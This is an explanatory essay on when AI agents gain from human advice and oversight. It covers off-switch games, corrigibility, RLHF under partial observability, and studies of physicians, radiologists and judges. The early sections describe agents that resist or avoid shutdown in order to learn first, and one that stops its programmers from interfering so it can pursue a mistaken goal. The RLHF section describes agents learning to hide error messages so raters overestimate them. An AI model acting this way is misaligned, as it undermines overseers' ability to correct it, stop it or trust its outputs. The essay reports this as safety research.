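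The faulty agent is uncertain about the person's goal, as "The Off-Switch Game" recommends, but it considers the wrong possibilities. It calculates that her advice has no value because no answer would change what it does. If the programmers hard-code the agent to obey every shutdown order, the person can order the safe option and shut the agent down if it disobeys, which gives an expected result of 0.9. This fails if a faulty agent can take a route on which nobody can give the order.

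### Fully updated deference

An agent can also be overconfident without any such bug. Suppose it puts the probability that its action is good at 0.99 and thinks the person errs 2% of the time. It values acting at 0.98 and deferring at 0.97, so it acts. But if the true probability is 0.6, acting is worth 0.2 and deferring is worth 0.58, so the agent loses most of the available value even though acting was the better choice by its own estimates.

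The essay *updated deference* argues that a capable agent might resist shutdown well before it became so confident. An uncertain agent may prefer being shut down to acting on a bad guess, but it may prefer even more to keep running, learn all it can about people's goals by observing them, and then act. If it expects to do this successfully, it has a reason to avoid the off switch now. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal, but they had already noted that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

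An agent that ends up with the right goal need not cause harm. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives an example of an agent that learns from people but ends up with the wrong goal, because what they really want is not among the goals it considers. The agent believes that people want only blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When its programmers try to stop it making blue paperclips, it could let them, since they are likely to pursue whichever goal is correct. But it does better by its own standards by finding out their favourite colour, preventing them from interfering and filling the universe with red paperclips.

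The same article contains an exchange between Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell replied that an agent could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given the true one a probability of zero. He said that an agent with something left to learn would act cautiously and ask permission, and that if its final goal were only slightly wrong, people would probably still be much better off than without its help. Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expected that any rule for learning goals that people can currently write down would lead to something very far from what they want.

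Both agree that an agent with the right goal could eventually act without advice. They disagree about how likely an agent is to have a wrong goal that people can no longer correct, and neither of the following results settles this. The Minecraft assistant shows that an agent can handle uncertainty over an enormous number of goals, but all of them were houses, and the right one was always among the possibilities. Milli and colleagues' simulations show that leaving something out makes an agent too disobedient, but they don't show that designers of real systems will leave out anything important.

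Another response is to stop relying on the agent's uncertainty. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can guarantee all five usual criteria for corrigibility across a class of POMDPs in which the agent can shut down or tamper with its rewards. The paper instead proposes separate safety goals that take priority over the task. An agent with such goals would obey a shutdown order even if it thought the order was a mistake. Carey similarly recommends a small, thoroughly checked shutdown module that works even when the rest of the program is faulty.

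### Why behaviour does not identify a goal

An agent whose world model predicted everything a person would do still could not work out what she wanted without further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all her biases. The agent can observe only the resulting policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Suppose a patient always refuses a sedating drug. She may value being alert and choose well, value drowsiness and choose as badly as possible, or not care and refuse out of habit. All three explanations predict the same refusals, but they give the agent different reasons for respecting them.

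In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, watching a person who always chooses well in many different environments can remove much of the ambiguity about her reward. This doesn't help in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, because the planner can also account for her behaviour in every new environment. They give the agent perfect knowledge of her policy and the dynamics, so it can learn nothing more by watching her.

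Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do, makes it harder to infer what a person wants. The simplest explanations of the person's behavior include one in which they want nothing and merely follow their policy. Reversing both the rewards and the planner also turns any reasonable explanation into its opposite with almost no extra complexity. The agent therefore needs normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake or as evidence of a preference, and no observation can supply them. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally.

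This result supports the view that a model of the dynamics cannot supply the goal, but it also limits what advice can do. If the patient says "I want to stay alert", her statement is one more piece of behaviour, and no amount of advice would reveal her wishes unless the agent assumes something about how her words relate to them. With a sensible assumption, such as that patients usually mean what they say about drowsiness, one sentence may be enough.

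### Asking permission from someone who knows less

In the off-switch game, the person knows the value of the action. In practice, she may lack facts that the agent has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has obtained code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these values:

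| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission without describing the code, a user with version 1.0 expects −1 and refuses, while a user with version 2.0 expects +2 and agrees. The average result is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. Without further communication, the best plan is to run legacy code immediately and ask only about modern code. A user who hears the question then knows that the code is modern, so she refuses it on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. So even an assistant that shares the goal of a perfectly rational user may do best by sometimes acting without giving her a chance to stop it.

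The user could also tell the assistant which version she has. It would then run only compatible code, for an average of (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2, and would never need her permission. Garber and colleagues prove that some optimal plan never defers to the person whenever she can communicate everything she observes, or when her observations add nothing to the agent's. Similarly, in Zhang and Bareinboim's theorem, advice didn't help when it depended on nothing hidden. If the agent's observations add nothing to the person's, the agent can always defer without loss.

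Between these extremes, giving the user more information can lead the assistant to ask her less often. This happened in a version of the example with three operating systems, where letting her see the full version number also raised the average result from 1 to 4/3. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds a penalty for asking. In its two-state example, if the assistant asks only in the riskier state, the request reveals the state to the person. If it asks in both, she can't tell them apart and has to approve or refuse both alike. A rule requiring permission for everything can therefore leave the person less informed when she gives it.

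### Feedback from people who see less

The same gap causes a different problem when people's judgments train the agent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the agent learns to score well on that model. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine what happens when the agent sees the full situation and people see only part of it. They assume that people rate what they see by its expected value, given their beliefs about what they can't see.

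One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and not trying 0. Installing openly is then worth 0.5 on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth 0. But an evaluator who sees a log with no messages may think there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it didn't try. She then rates the log −0.6 instead of −6. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth 2.7 on average, so RLHF teaches the agent to hide them.

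Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the agent scores better by making people overestimate its results. In the opposite failure, overjustification, the agent gives up real value to stop people underestimating it, for instance by producing long logs that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues prove that if what people see is fully determined by the state, a policy that is best under RLHF but not by the true standard shows at least one of these failures compared with a policy that is best by the true standard but not under RLHF.

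Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve the problem, because evaluators keep making the same misjudgment. Modelling what they can see helps. In four simulated tests, this produced the best policy three times, while ordinary RLHF never did, although the researchers attributed one success to luck. But even unlimited feedback and a perfect model of people's beliefs can leave the goal ambiguous. If a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, people's choices reveal only an average value for the two cases. A reward function that greatly favours suppressing errors can then fit the feedback as well as the correct one. To tell them apart, the agent needs feedback from somebody who has seen more.

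### AI judges in place of people

Language models can now make many of the comparisons that RLHF requires. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model chooses between two outputs, often by applying a written "constitution" of principles. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that this can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost. That conclusion relies on a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, so it is based on older models. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes similar results, in which human evaluators had no significant preference between models trained on human feedback and those trained on AI feedback, but rated the latter as more harmless.

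Sources differ on how noisy AI judges are. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) warns that AI preferences may be noisier than human ones. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning* repeats the more common view that human feedback is noisy but not very biased, while AI feedback is consistent but biased. The difference matters because averaging reduces noise but not bias. If 25 people independently judge a pair of answers and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. An AI judge that is consistently wrong about one kind of answer will still be wrong after 25 attempts. This is a reason to keep collecting some human judgments, and the 2026 review describes methods for combining a small number of them with many biased AI labels.

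People still supply the standard. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that humans write the constitution that guides AI feedback. An AI judge can then apply it to millions of examples so that people don't have to. This strongly supports treating that kind of human feedback as training data, at least for qualities on which people mostly agree, such as clarity.

A prediction of what people generally prefer is less useful for an individual patient. If 95% of similar patients would accept drowsiness for a better chance of recovery, and a right guess scores +1 and a wrong one −1, asking the patient can add up to 0.05 by the arithmetic of the off-switch game. That may be too little to justify asking about a minor side effect, but some of a patient's decisions matter far more. A perfect prediction of people's judgments would also include their mistakes, so an AI judge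 that copied the evaluator in the software example would approve of hidden errors too.

### Preferences that change

Milli and colleagues assume that θ never changes, which is why their robot can eventually stop listening. Lang and colleagues also assume a fixed reward function, though they mention work on evaluators whose choices depend on a hidden internal state, similar to an emotion, that changes over time.

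If θ can change, an agent that has learned it becomes less certain again. Suppose a patient wants a treatment today, and there is a 2% chance before each later visit that her preference reverses. After n visits, the probability that she still wants it is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.96ⁿ.

If she answers wrongly 10% of the time, asking is worthwhile once this probability falls below 0.9, which happens after six visits. An agent that assumed her preference was permanent would never ask again. So she remains useful as an adviser as long as her wishes can change in ways the agent cannot predict from other evidence. If they change slowly, the agent needs to ask only occasionally, whereas one that depends on a physician to notice each day's mood must ask daily.

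The agent also has to decide what counts as a change in the human's goal. If a patient who has always taken a drug refuses it one morning, she may want something different, or she may want the same thing and be too tired to judge. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about people whose "best self" wants something other than what they are currently doing. The agent cannot tell from the refusal alone which explanation is right. It could ask her again when she is rested, but somebody would first have to decide that her rested answer should count for more.

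## Do human decisions contain useful information that the AI lacks?

Zhang and Bareinboim invented their physicians, along with the moods and money troubles that influenced the physicians' decisions. A hospital considering consulting real physicians indefinitely needs evidence that their decisions contain information about the outcome that the agent lacks, that this information is valuable enough to justify asking for it, and that the person or program combining it with the agent's own information manages to use it. Evidence for one of these points is easily mistaken for evidence for another, but the physicians' decisions may contain information of little value, or valuable information that goes unused.

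### Why comparing accuracy does not settle the question

Psychologists have known since at least 1954 that simple statistical formulas often predict better than experts. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) uses a small model to show why experts may still have something to add even then.

Suppose the severity of an illness is X + U, where X is 3 or −3, U is 1 or −1, and all combinations are equally likely. An algorithm sees only X. Its best prediction is X, which is always off by 1, so its average squared error is 1. A physician sees both X and U but counts each as only 1 or −1, depending on its sign, and adds them up. Her prediction is always off by 2, so her average squared error is 4. But a program that has both X and her prediction can work out U and predict the severity perfectly.

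Suppose a second physician looks only at X and always answers 1 or −1. Her average squared error is 5, not much worse than her colleague's, but she adds no information that the algorithm lacks. Comparing the two physicians' accuracy therefore gives the hospital little indication of which one to consult.

### Swapping the experts' decisions

Alur and colleagues designed a procedure called ExpertTest to tell such experts apart. Write X for the features that an algorithm could use, Y for the outcome and Ŷ for the expert's judgment. The null hypothesis is

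Y ⊥ Ŷ | X,

which means that among cases with the same features, the expert's judgment is unrelated to the outcome. If this is true, exchanging a physician's decisions about two patients with the same features should not, on average, make those decisions any worse.

The analyst first finds L pairs of cases whose features are identical or as similar as possible. For each pair, she tosses a coin and, on heads, swaps the expert's two judgments but leaves the outcomes unchanged. She repeats this process to make K artificial data sets, then counts the expert's mistakes in the real data and in each artificial set. If the expert used only the features, the real data should look like any other of the K + 1 sets. If the expert makes more mistakes in nearly all the artificial sets than in the real data, the expert must have been telling apart cases that look the same to the algorithm. The p-value is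 roughly the proportion of artificial sets in which the expert makes fewer mistakes than in the real data, with ties broken at random.

Because the procedure doesn't involve any particular algorithm, a positive result applies to every algorithm limited to the same features, including ones nobody has built yet.

Imperfect pairs weaken the test. Alur and colleagues prove that if the analyst rejects the null hypothesis whenever the proportion is at most α, her chance of a false alarm is at most

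α + 1 − (1 − ε)^L + 1/(K + 1),

where ε measures how far the worst pair departs from a fair coin toss. With identical features, ε is zero. With 1,000 pairs and an ε of only 0.0001, the middle part of the expression already adds up to 0.095. Small differences within pairs can therefore undermine a result that seems highly significant.

### Patients with bleeding in the emergency room

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Emergency physicians decided whether to admit each patient. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, estimates the risk from nine characteristics, such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and whether the patient has fainted. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and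 a discharge as wrong if the patient died or returned to hospital within 30 days.

The physicians admitted 86% of the patients, and only 55% of their decisions were correct. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 would have been correct for 79% of patients. But that rule would have sent home 27% of the patients who had a bad outcome, while the physicians sent home only 1%. A more cautious rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 would have sent home 2% of those patients and been correct for 60% of all patients.

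The table below shows the results of the swapping test with 1,000 artificial data sets. The patients in each pair had identical features, except in 265 of the 1,808 pairs in the last row.

| Pairs of patients | Physicians right about both, and a swap makes both wrong | Physicians wrong about both, and a swap makes both right | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
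| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

In most pairs a swap makes no difference, because the physicians admitted both patients or because both patients had the same outcome. Only 44 of the 1,000 identical pairs provided evidence, and in 42 of those the physicians admitted the right patient and sent the other home. This is strong evidence that they knew something the nine features did not show. For example, they may have known whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but do not count towards the score.

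The result holds only for those nine features. If the hospital also recorded blood thinners, it would have to run the test again, and the physicians' advantage might shrink or disappear. The score also uses coarse categories, so two "identical" patients can have somewhat different haemoglobin levels, and a physician could tell them apart by reading the exact number in the record. Alur and colleagues got similar results with other definitions of the features, so the coarse categories are less likely to explain the physicians' advantage.

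A bigger concern is that the decision can affect the outcome. An admitted patient may receive an urgent treatment, which then counts as proof that she needed to be admitted. If the physician had sent her home, the bleeding might have stopped and the discharge would have counted as correct. This would make physicians seem better informed than they are. The problem is probably modest in these hospitals, because a separate specialist usually decided on the treatment and the researchers could see which discharged patients came back, but the test itself cannot rule it out.

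### Cases that no available algorithm can tell apart

Matching cases are harder to find as the number of features grows. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the same patients by the nine features and got 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. Two X-ray images would almost never match exactly.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore look for cases that are different but that no algorithm in a chosen class can usefully tell apart. For a class of algorithms F and a small number α, a group of cases S is indistinguishable if every algorithm f in F satisfies

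|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α.

No algorithm's predictions have more than a slight linear relationship with the outcome within the group. The algorithms may be very good at deciding which group a patient belongs to, but they add little to predicting how outcomes differ among patients in the same group.

If an expert's judgments still vary with the outcome inside such a group, using them can improve on every algorithm in the class F. Alur and colleagues prove that a simple linear formula based on the expert's judgment has a squared error at least 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α lower than that of any algorithm in F. For example, suppose half the patients in a group have a disease, and a physician's yes-or-no diagnosis is right 70% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. The covariance is 0.1, so using her diagnosis lowers the squared error by 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21. If her diagnoses are unrelated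 to the outcome, the formula gives them no weight.

The researchers tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists. The radiologists and the algorithms were about equally good overall at diagnosing a partly or fully collapsed lung. But all eight algorithms diagnosed the condition in the same 148 patients (29.6%), some of whom didn't have it. Among these patients, the three radiologists correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of those without the condition, and missed 16%, 27% and 7% of those with it. By a standard correlation measure, each radiologist did better in this group than every algorithm.

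The practical gain is much smaller than this suggests. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung, so the algorithms, which diagnosed everyone, were right about 106. Two radiologists were right about 107 and the third about 97. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, following one of the two better radiologists adds only one correct diagnosis. If missing a collapsed lung is clearly worse than a false alarm, the hospital does better to ignore any single radiologist and treat all 148 patients as ill. The radiologists' answers are informative, but they rarely justify a different action. The same was true of the physician in an earlier example whose advice was only slightly better than chance.

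This experiment also provides little evidence about hidden facts. The radiologists saw the same images as the algorithms, so a better algorithm might learn to find whatever the radiologists noticed. The "correct" diagnosis was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so the comparison favours the radiologists if people in their profession share certain habits.

Alur and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task with no experts. People looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. An algorithm that used 33 features of the photographs, such as the number of people, was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human guessers. Still, people's guesses helped to predict the outcome among photographs that the algorithm scored alike. The guesses may have helped only because people saw the whole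 photograph, including useful information that the researchers' list of features left out.

### From detecting information to measuring it

In the emergency-room data, the physicians' decisions contained useful information, but its effect on predictions was small. In the 2024 follow-up, Alur, Laine and colleagues sorted the patients into seven groups within which simple decision trees could not predict who was at risk. The physicians' decisions still helped to predict outcomes within these groups. The researchers then tested whether the decisions improved predictions for 724 patients they had set aside. The average squared error was 0.136 with the decisions and 0.144 without them, and the difference was not statistically significant.

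Physicians' judgment can help with some patients even when an average over all patients doesn't show it. Alur and colleagues compared rules that, for each group of patients, admit everyone, discharge everyone, or leave the decision to the physician. Under one rule, physicians decided for only one of the seven groups, and 86% of decisions were automated. This rule admitted 97.4% of patients who had a bad outcome and 53.6% of those who didn't, compared with 99.7% and 77.0% for the physicians. At the study's overall rate of bad outcomes, that means about 136 fewer unnecessary admissions per 1,000 patients, and about 10 more patients wrongly sent home. Clinical guidelines call for catching at least 99% of serious cases, so a hospital could not simply adopt this rule. The researchers also selected such rules from 2,187 candidates by their results on the same 724 patients, so this one would probably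 do somewhat worse on new patients.

A general measure of size has to take account of what people do with the information. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, define one using the value of information from decision theory. Let R(V) be the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees the signal V and uses it as well as possible, and R(∅) the payoff without any signal. The information value of V is

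R(V) − R(∅).

The signal can be a blood test, an AI's prediction or a person's decision. In the first section's example, learning whether a patient was under severe stress was worth 0.15, and following a physician who usually recognised stress was worth 0.08. Her decisions therefore contained just over half of the value available from that information.

To find out what a person adds to an AI, Guo and colleagues compare the ideal payoff from both signals with the ideal payoff from the AI's predictions alone:

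R(AI and human) − R(AI).

The reverse comparison shows what the AI adds to the person. The analyst has to estimate R by training a model on past cases, so the answer depends on how good that model is.

### Deepfakes and chest X-rays

Guo and colleagues applied the measure to an earlier study in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or AI-generated fakes, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Payoffs depended on the squared error of each person's stated probability. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's unaided decisions contained about 15%. Their decisions after seeing the AI's prediction contained about 30%. They could have reached 65% by copying the AI, so they lost more than half of the value in its predictions.

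"Available" here means what could be learned from the AI's predictions, the human decisions and seven features that researchers had labelled by hand, such as blurriness or a flickering face. A video contains much more than that, so the percentages would change with a richer description. Knowing whether a face flickered would have improved people's decisions more than the AI's predictions. The AI's predictions would have gained more from knowing whether the video showed a person with dark skin, so people were probably already making better use of that fact or of something related to it.

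The 15% does not show how much people could add to the AI. Their information might add nothing because it overlaps entirely with the AI's, or it might be worth more in combination with the AI's than alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A physician and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and their errors are independent. If only one of them has examined the patient and flags her, she has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. That may be too low to justify treatment, in which case the opinion could be worthless by itself. If both flag her, the chance is 83.1%, so the same opinion could be very valuable when combined with the other.

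A second demonstration by Guo and colleagues measured this added value directly. They trained five image models on 12,228 chest X-rays and compared them with radiologists' written reports. They used blood tests for heart problems as the correct answer, so that radiologists weren't judged by other radiologists' opinions. The reports added information to every model, and vice versa. This is better evidence that radiologists have information these models lack, though it doesn't show whether that information was in the image or elsewhere. Like the emergency-room study, this one did not test a current language model that can read a patient's whole record, and physicians might have less to add to such a model.

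### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Bail decisions provide evidence from judges' everyday work. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and the law allows her to consider only the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. She sees the defendant in person, while a risk-scoring algorithm has only recorded facts, so she can use information that the algorithm lacks.

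In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm to predict both judges' decisions and defendants' behaviour. They concluded that a key problem is that judges treat noise as signal. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct from defendants' recorded characteristics.

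Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who could override an algorithm's recommendations. For each judge, they compared the actual rate of defendant misconduct with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same proportion of defendants. This keeps a lenient judge from looking unskilled just because she releases more people.

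The comparison is difficult because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues relied on the city having assigned defendants to judges almost at random. Lenient judges release many of the kinds of defendants that strict judges detain, so the researchers extrapolated from the lenient judges' results to estimate the missing outcomes. The findings depend on that extrapolation but were similar under several ways of doing it.

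On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by overriding at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm.

The better judges differed from the others in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, for similar defendants, and used the recorded facts in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues built a program that imitated each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges outperformed their imitation, so their decisions must have contained useful information that was not in the records. The other judges did worse than their imitation, so whatever they added to the recorded facts was mostly noise.

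In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

This is probably the best field evidence that people can have useful information that an algorithm lacks, and that most people in the same job may not turn it into better decisions. Averaging over all the judges would have hidden the minority who did. But the study measures how well judges decide when they have the last word, so it doesn't rule out that a program could use the opinions of the other 90% as evidence. If a judge's overrides are reliably worse than chance, a program could learn to reverse them, as the counterfactual agent did with Zhang and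 Bareinboim's physicians.

### Whether teams use the information

Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. As Guo and colleagues report, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that human–AI teams did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The standard is demanding because a team can fall short of it even when the AI helps the person a great deal. For example, a person might be right 65% of the time, an AI 80% and the two together 75%.

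Professional radiologists show the same difficulty. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, when Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave them AI predictions, correct decisions did not become more likely on average unless contextual information was also included.

In the deepfake, bail and radiology studies, a person received the AI's output and made the final decision, and people often made poor use of that output. The hospital's agent would instead take the physician's opinion as an input and make the decision itself. A program can learn from past cases how much weight to give an opinion, as Alur and colleagues' method does. The studies are therefore weak evidence against consulting physicians, but they do give good reason not to assume that a physician who sees the agent's recommendation will improve on it.

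Amin and colleagues analyse one reason why people waste an AI's information. In their mathematical model, a person and an AI each collect clues from a common pool, and they have some clues in common. The overlap, λ, is the fraction of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person treats the AI's answer as an independent second opinion and so counts the shared clues twice, an error called correlation neglect.

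Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows at the start, τ_H the precision of the person's clues and τ_A that of the AI's, where higher precision means less error. With T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A, the average squared error of a person who double-counts is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T².

The first term is what she would achieve if the two opinions really were independent. The second is the penalty for overlap. With τ₀ and τ_H both set to 1 and an overlap of 60%, the formulas in the paper give these errors:

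| Precision of the AI | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, double-counting | Person and AI, combined perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

A weak AI makes the person's decisions slightly worse, but an AI as good as the person improves them despite the double-counting. Once the AI is 50% more precise than the person, the hospital does better using the AI alone than letting this person interpret its advice. More generally, if the overlap is below one half, the AI always improves the person's decisions. If the overlap is above a higher threshold, 75% in this example, the person with the AI never does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

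Amin and colleagues conclude that automation will eventually outperform people using AI if AI improves but people's use of it does not. This holds when the person keeps double-counting and has the final say. The last column of the table shows that the person's information still helps a program that combines it correctly with the AI's, even when the AI is stronger than the person. But with the strongest AI, this information reduces the error only from 0.400 to 0.397, which might not be worth a physician's time. These numbers come from a model, and nobody has yet measured the overlap this way in a real hospital.

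If people lose information by double-counting, showing them which parts of an AI's prediction are new to them may help. Guo and colleagues tested this with 421 people who estimated house prices before and after seeing an AI's estimate. They used two AIs that were about equally accurate, but the second used two features disguised so that participants couldn't interpret them. With this second AI and an ordinary explanation, people's average error fell by 5.9 percentage points. It fell by 6.9 points when the explanation also highlighted where the AI had information that people usually missed. The extra improvement is modest, and the researchers had designed the task so that the AI would have information people lacked.

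### When people and AI make the same mistakes

Even a person who reasons perfectly may be unable to use an AI's advice safely if she doesn't know how good it is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when she can be sure of benefiting. If she knows exactly how her predictions, the AI's predictions and the truth are related, she can benefit from any new information in the AI's predictions. If she knows only that the AI is at least somewhat informative, the answer depends on how their errors are related. When the errors are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, a cautious rule that gives the AI a small weight is guaranteed to help. When the errors tend to go in the same direction, such a rule exists only if her predictions are poor enough, or the AI's good enough, to offset the overlap.

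Byun and Wilder measured the correlation between human errors and those of GPT-5, an OpenAI language model released in 2025. The correlation was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, and 0.216 for predictions about the results of 43 social science experiments. Some correlation is expected when events are hard to foresee, because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

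On ForecastBench, statistically recalibrating the human forecasts reduced their squared error from 0.514 to 0.154. Adding GPT-5's forecasts by the cautious rule left it at 0.154. The researchers also told the models to reason differently from people, for instance by taking a contrarian position. Only one of 12 combinations of instructions and tasks made the correlation negative. This happened on the social science experiments, where the error after combining fell from 0.00524 to 0.00490.

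These experiments tested whether an AI can help a human forecaster, but the correlation between their errors is the same in either direction, so a person who makes nearly the same errors as an AI will usually have little to add. Similar errors are unsurprising on questions about public events, since forecasters and language models draw on much of the same published information. A physician who has just examined a patient may have noticed something the AI has no access to, at least until someone enters it into the record.

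## Can memory, sensors or better data replace what the human sees?

The emergency-room physicians in Alur and colleagues' study knew something that the nine recorded features did not show. A hospital in that position could keep consulting its physicians or look for another way to give the agent the same information. The agent might infer a hidden fact from a patient's past results, or learn from better records to manage without it. The hospital could also measure the fact or ask about it. Bareinboim and colleagues argue that more data, memory and computing power will not by themselves solve every decision problem. How much these help a particular hospital depends on what kind of fact is hidden.

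### Hidden facts that last

In Zhang and Bareinboim's hospital example, a patient's mood and wealth are drawn anew at each visit, so her history doesn't help predict them. Real poverty often lasts for years, so suppose that her wealth never changes but her mood still does. When her hormone level is low, a wealthy patient has a 0.6 chance of a good result with the drug and 0.5 without it, averaged over both moods. For a poor patient, these chances are reversed. An agent that knew whether she was wealthy or poor could raise her chance of a good result from the usual 0.55 to only 0.6. An agent that had to learn this from her results would do so slowly, because a treatment that works 60% of the time is hard to distinguish from one that works 50% of the time. It would need roughly 110 visits to become 90% sure.

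Memory does much better if the lasting fact matters by itself. Suppose a gene determines which treatment suits the patient, with a 0.85 chance of a good result from the right treatment and 0.25 from the wrong one. The agent starts at 50–50 and gives the drug. After a good result, the probability that the drug suits her is 0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.25) = 0.77. After a bad one it is 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.75) = 0.17, and the agent switches. If it always gives the treatment that it thinks more likely to suit her, its first five visits go like this:

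| Visit | Chance of choosing the right treatment | Chance of a good result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 83% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 90% | 0.79 |
| 5 | 92% | 0.80 |

A physician whose decisions revealed the gene would let the agent reach 0.85 from the start. Her advice would add about 0.63 good results over five visits, with nearly half of that gain at the first visit. When the missing fact is a lasting one, like the gene, the agent needs to ask about it only once per patient. If nobody can answer, the agent can still learn from results, as long as the wrong treatment does no permanent harm.

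Many facts last for a while and then change. If the suitable treatment had a 10% chance of reversing between visits, then without new evidence a belief of 0.92 would fall to 0.84 by the next visit and to 0.64 after five visits.

### Copying an expert who knows more

The agent in that example observed whether each treatment worked. An agent that learns by imitation has only the expert's behaviour to learn from, and memory can then do harm. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied tasks in which the expert knows a fact that is hidden from the agent and stays fixed for a whole episode.

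The simplest task is like finding the one right lever in a row of five. An expert who knows the right lever presses it, say, 90% of the time. After each press, a light signals whether the lever was right, but it is wrong 30% of the time. An agent with memory could find the right lever by trying them and watching the light.

An agent trained only on recordings learns instead that a pressed lever is very probably the right one, because in the recordings the expert pressed it. When the agent acts alone, it presses a lever at random and then treats its own press as if it were the expert's. Suppose the light indicates that the lever was wrong. The agent should now give that lever a 10% probability of being right, but it gives 79%. If it presses the lever again and the light again indicates a mistake, the probability it gives the lever rises to 98%.

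Swamy and colleagues call this latching. In one of their simulations, the agent was still repeating its random first choice after 2,000 steps, so it succeeded in only one episode in five. A more careless expert can be easier to copy. If the expert erred half the time and the light were right 90% of the time, the same agent's confidence in its lever would drop to 10% after one bad signal, and it would try another. Small changes in the expert's error rate or the light's accuracy could switch the agent from success to failure.

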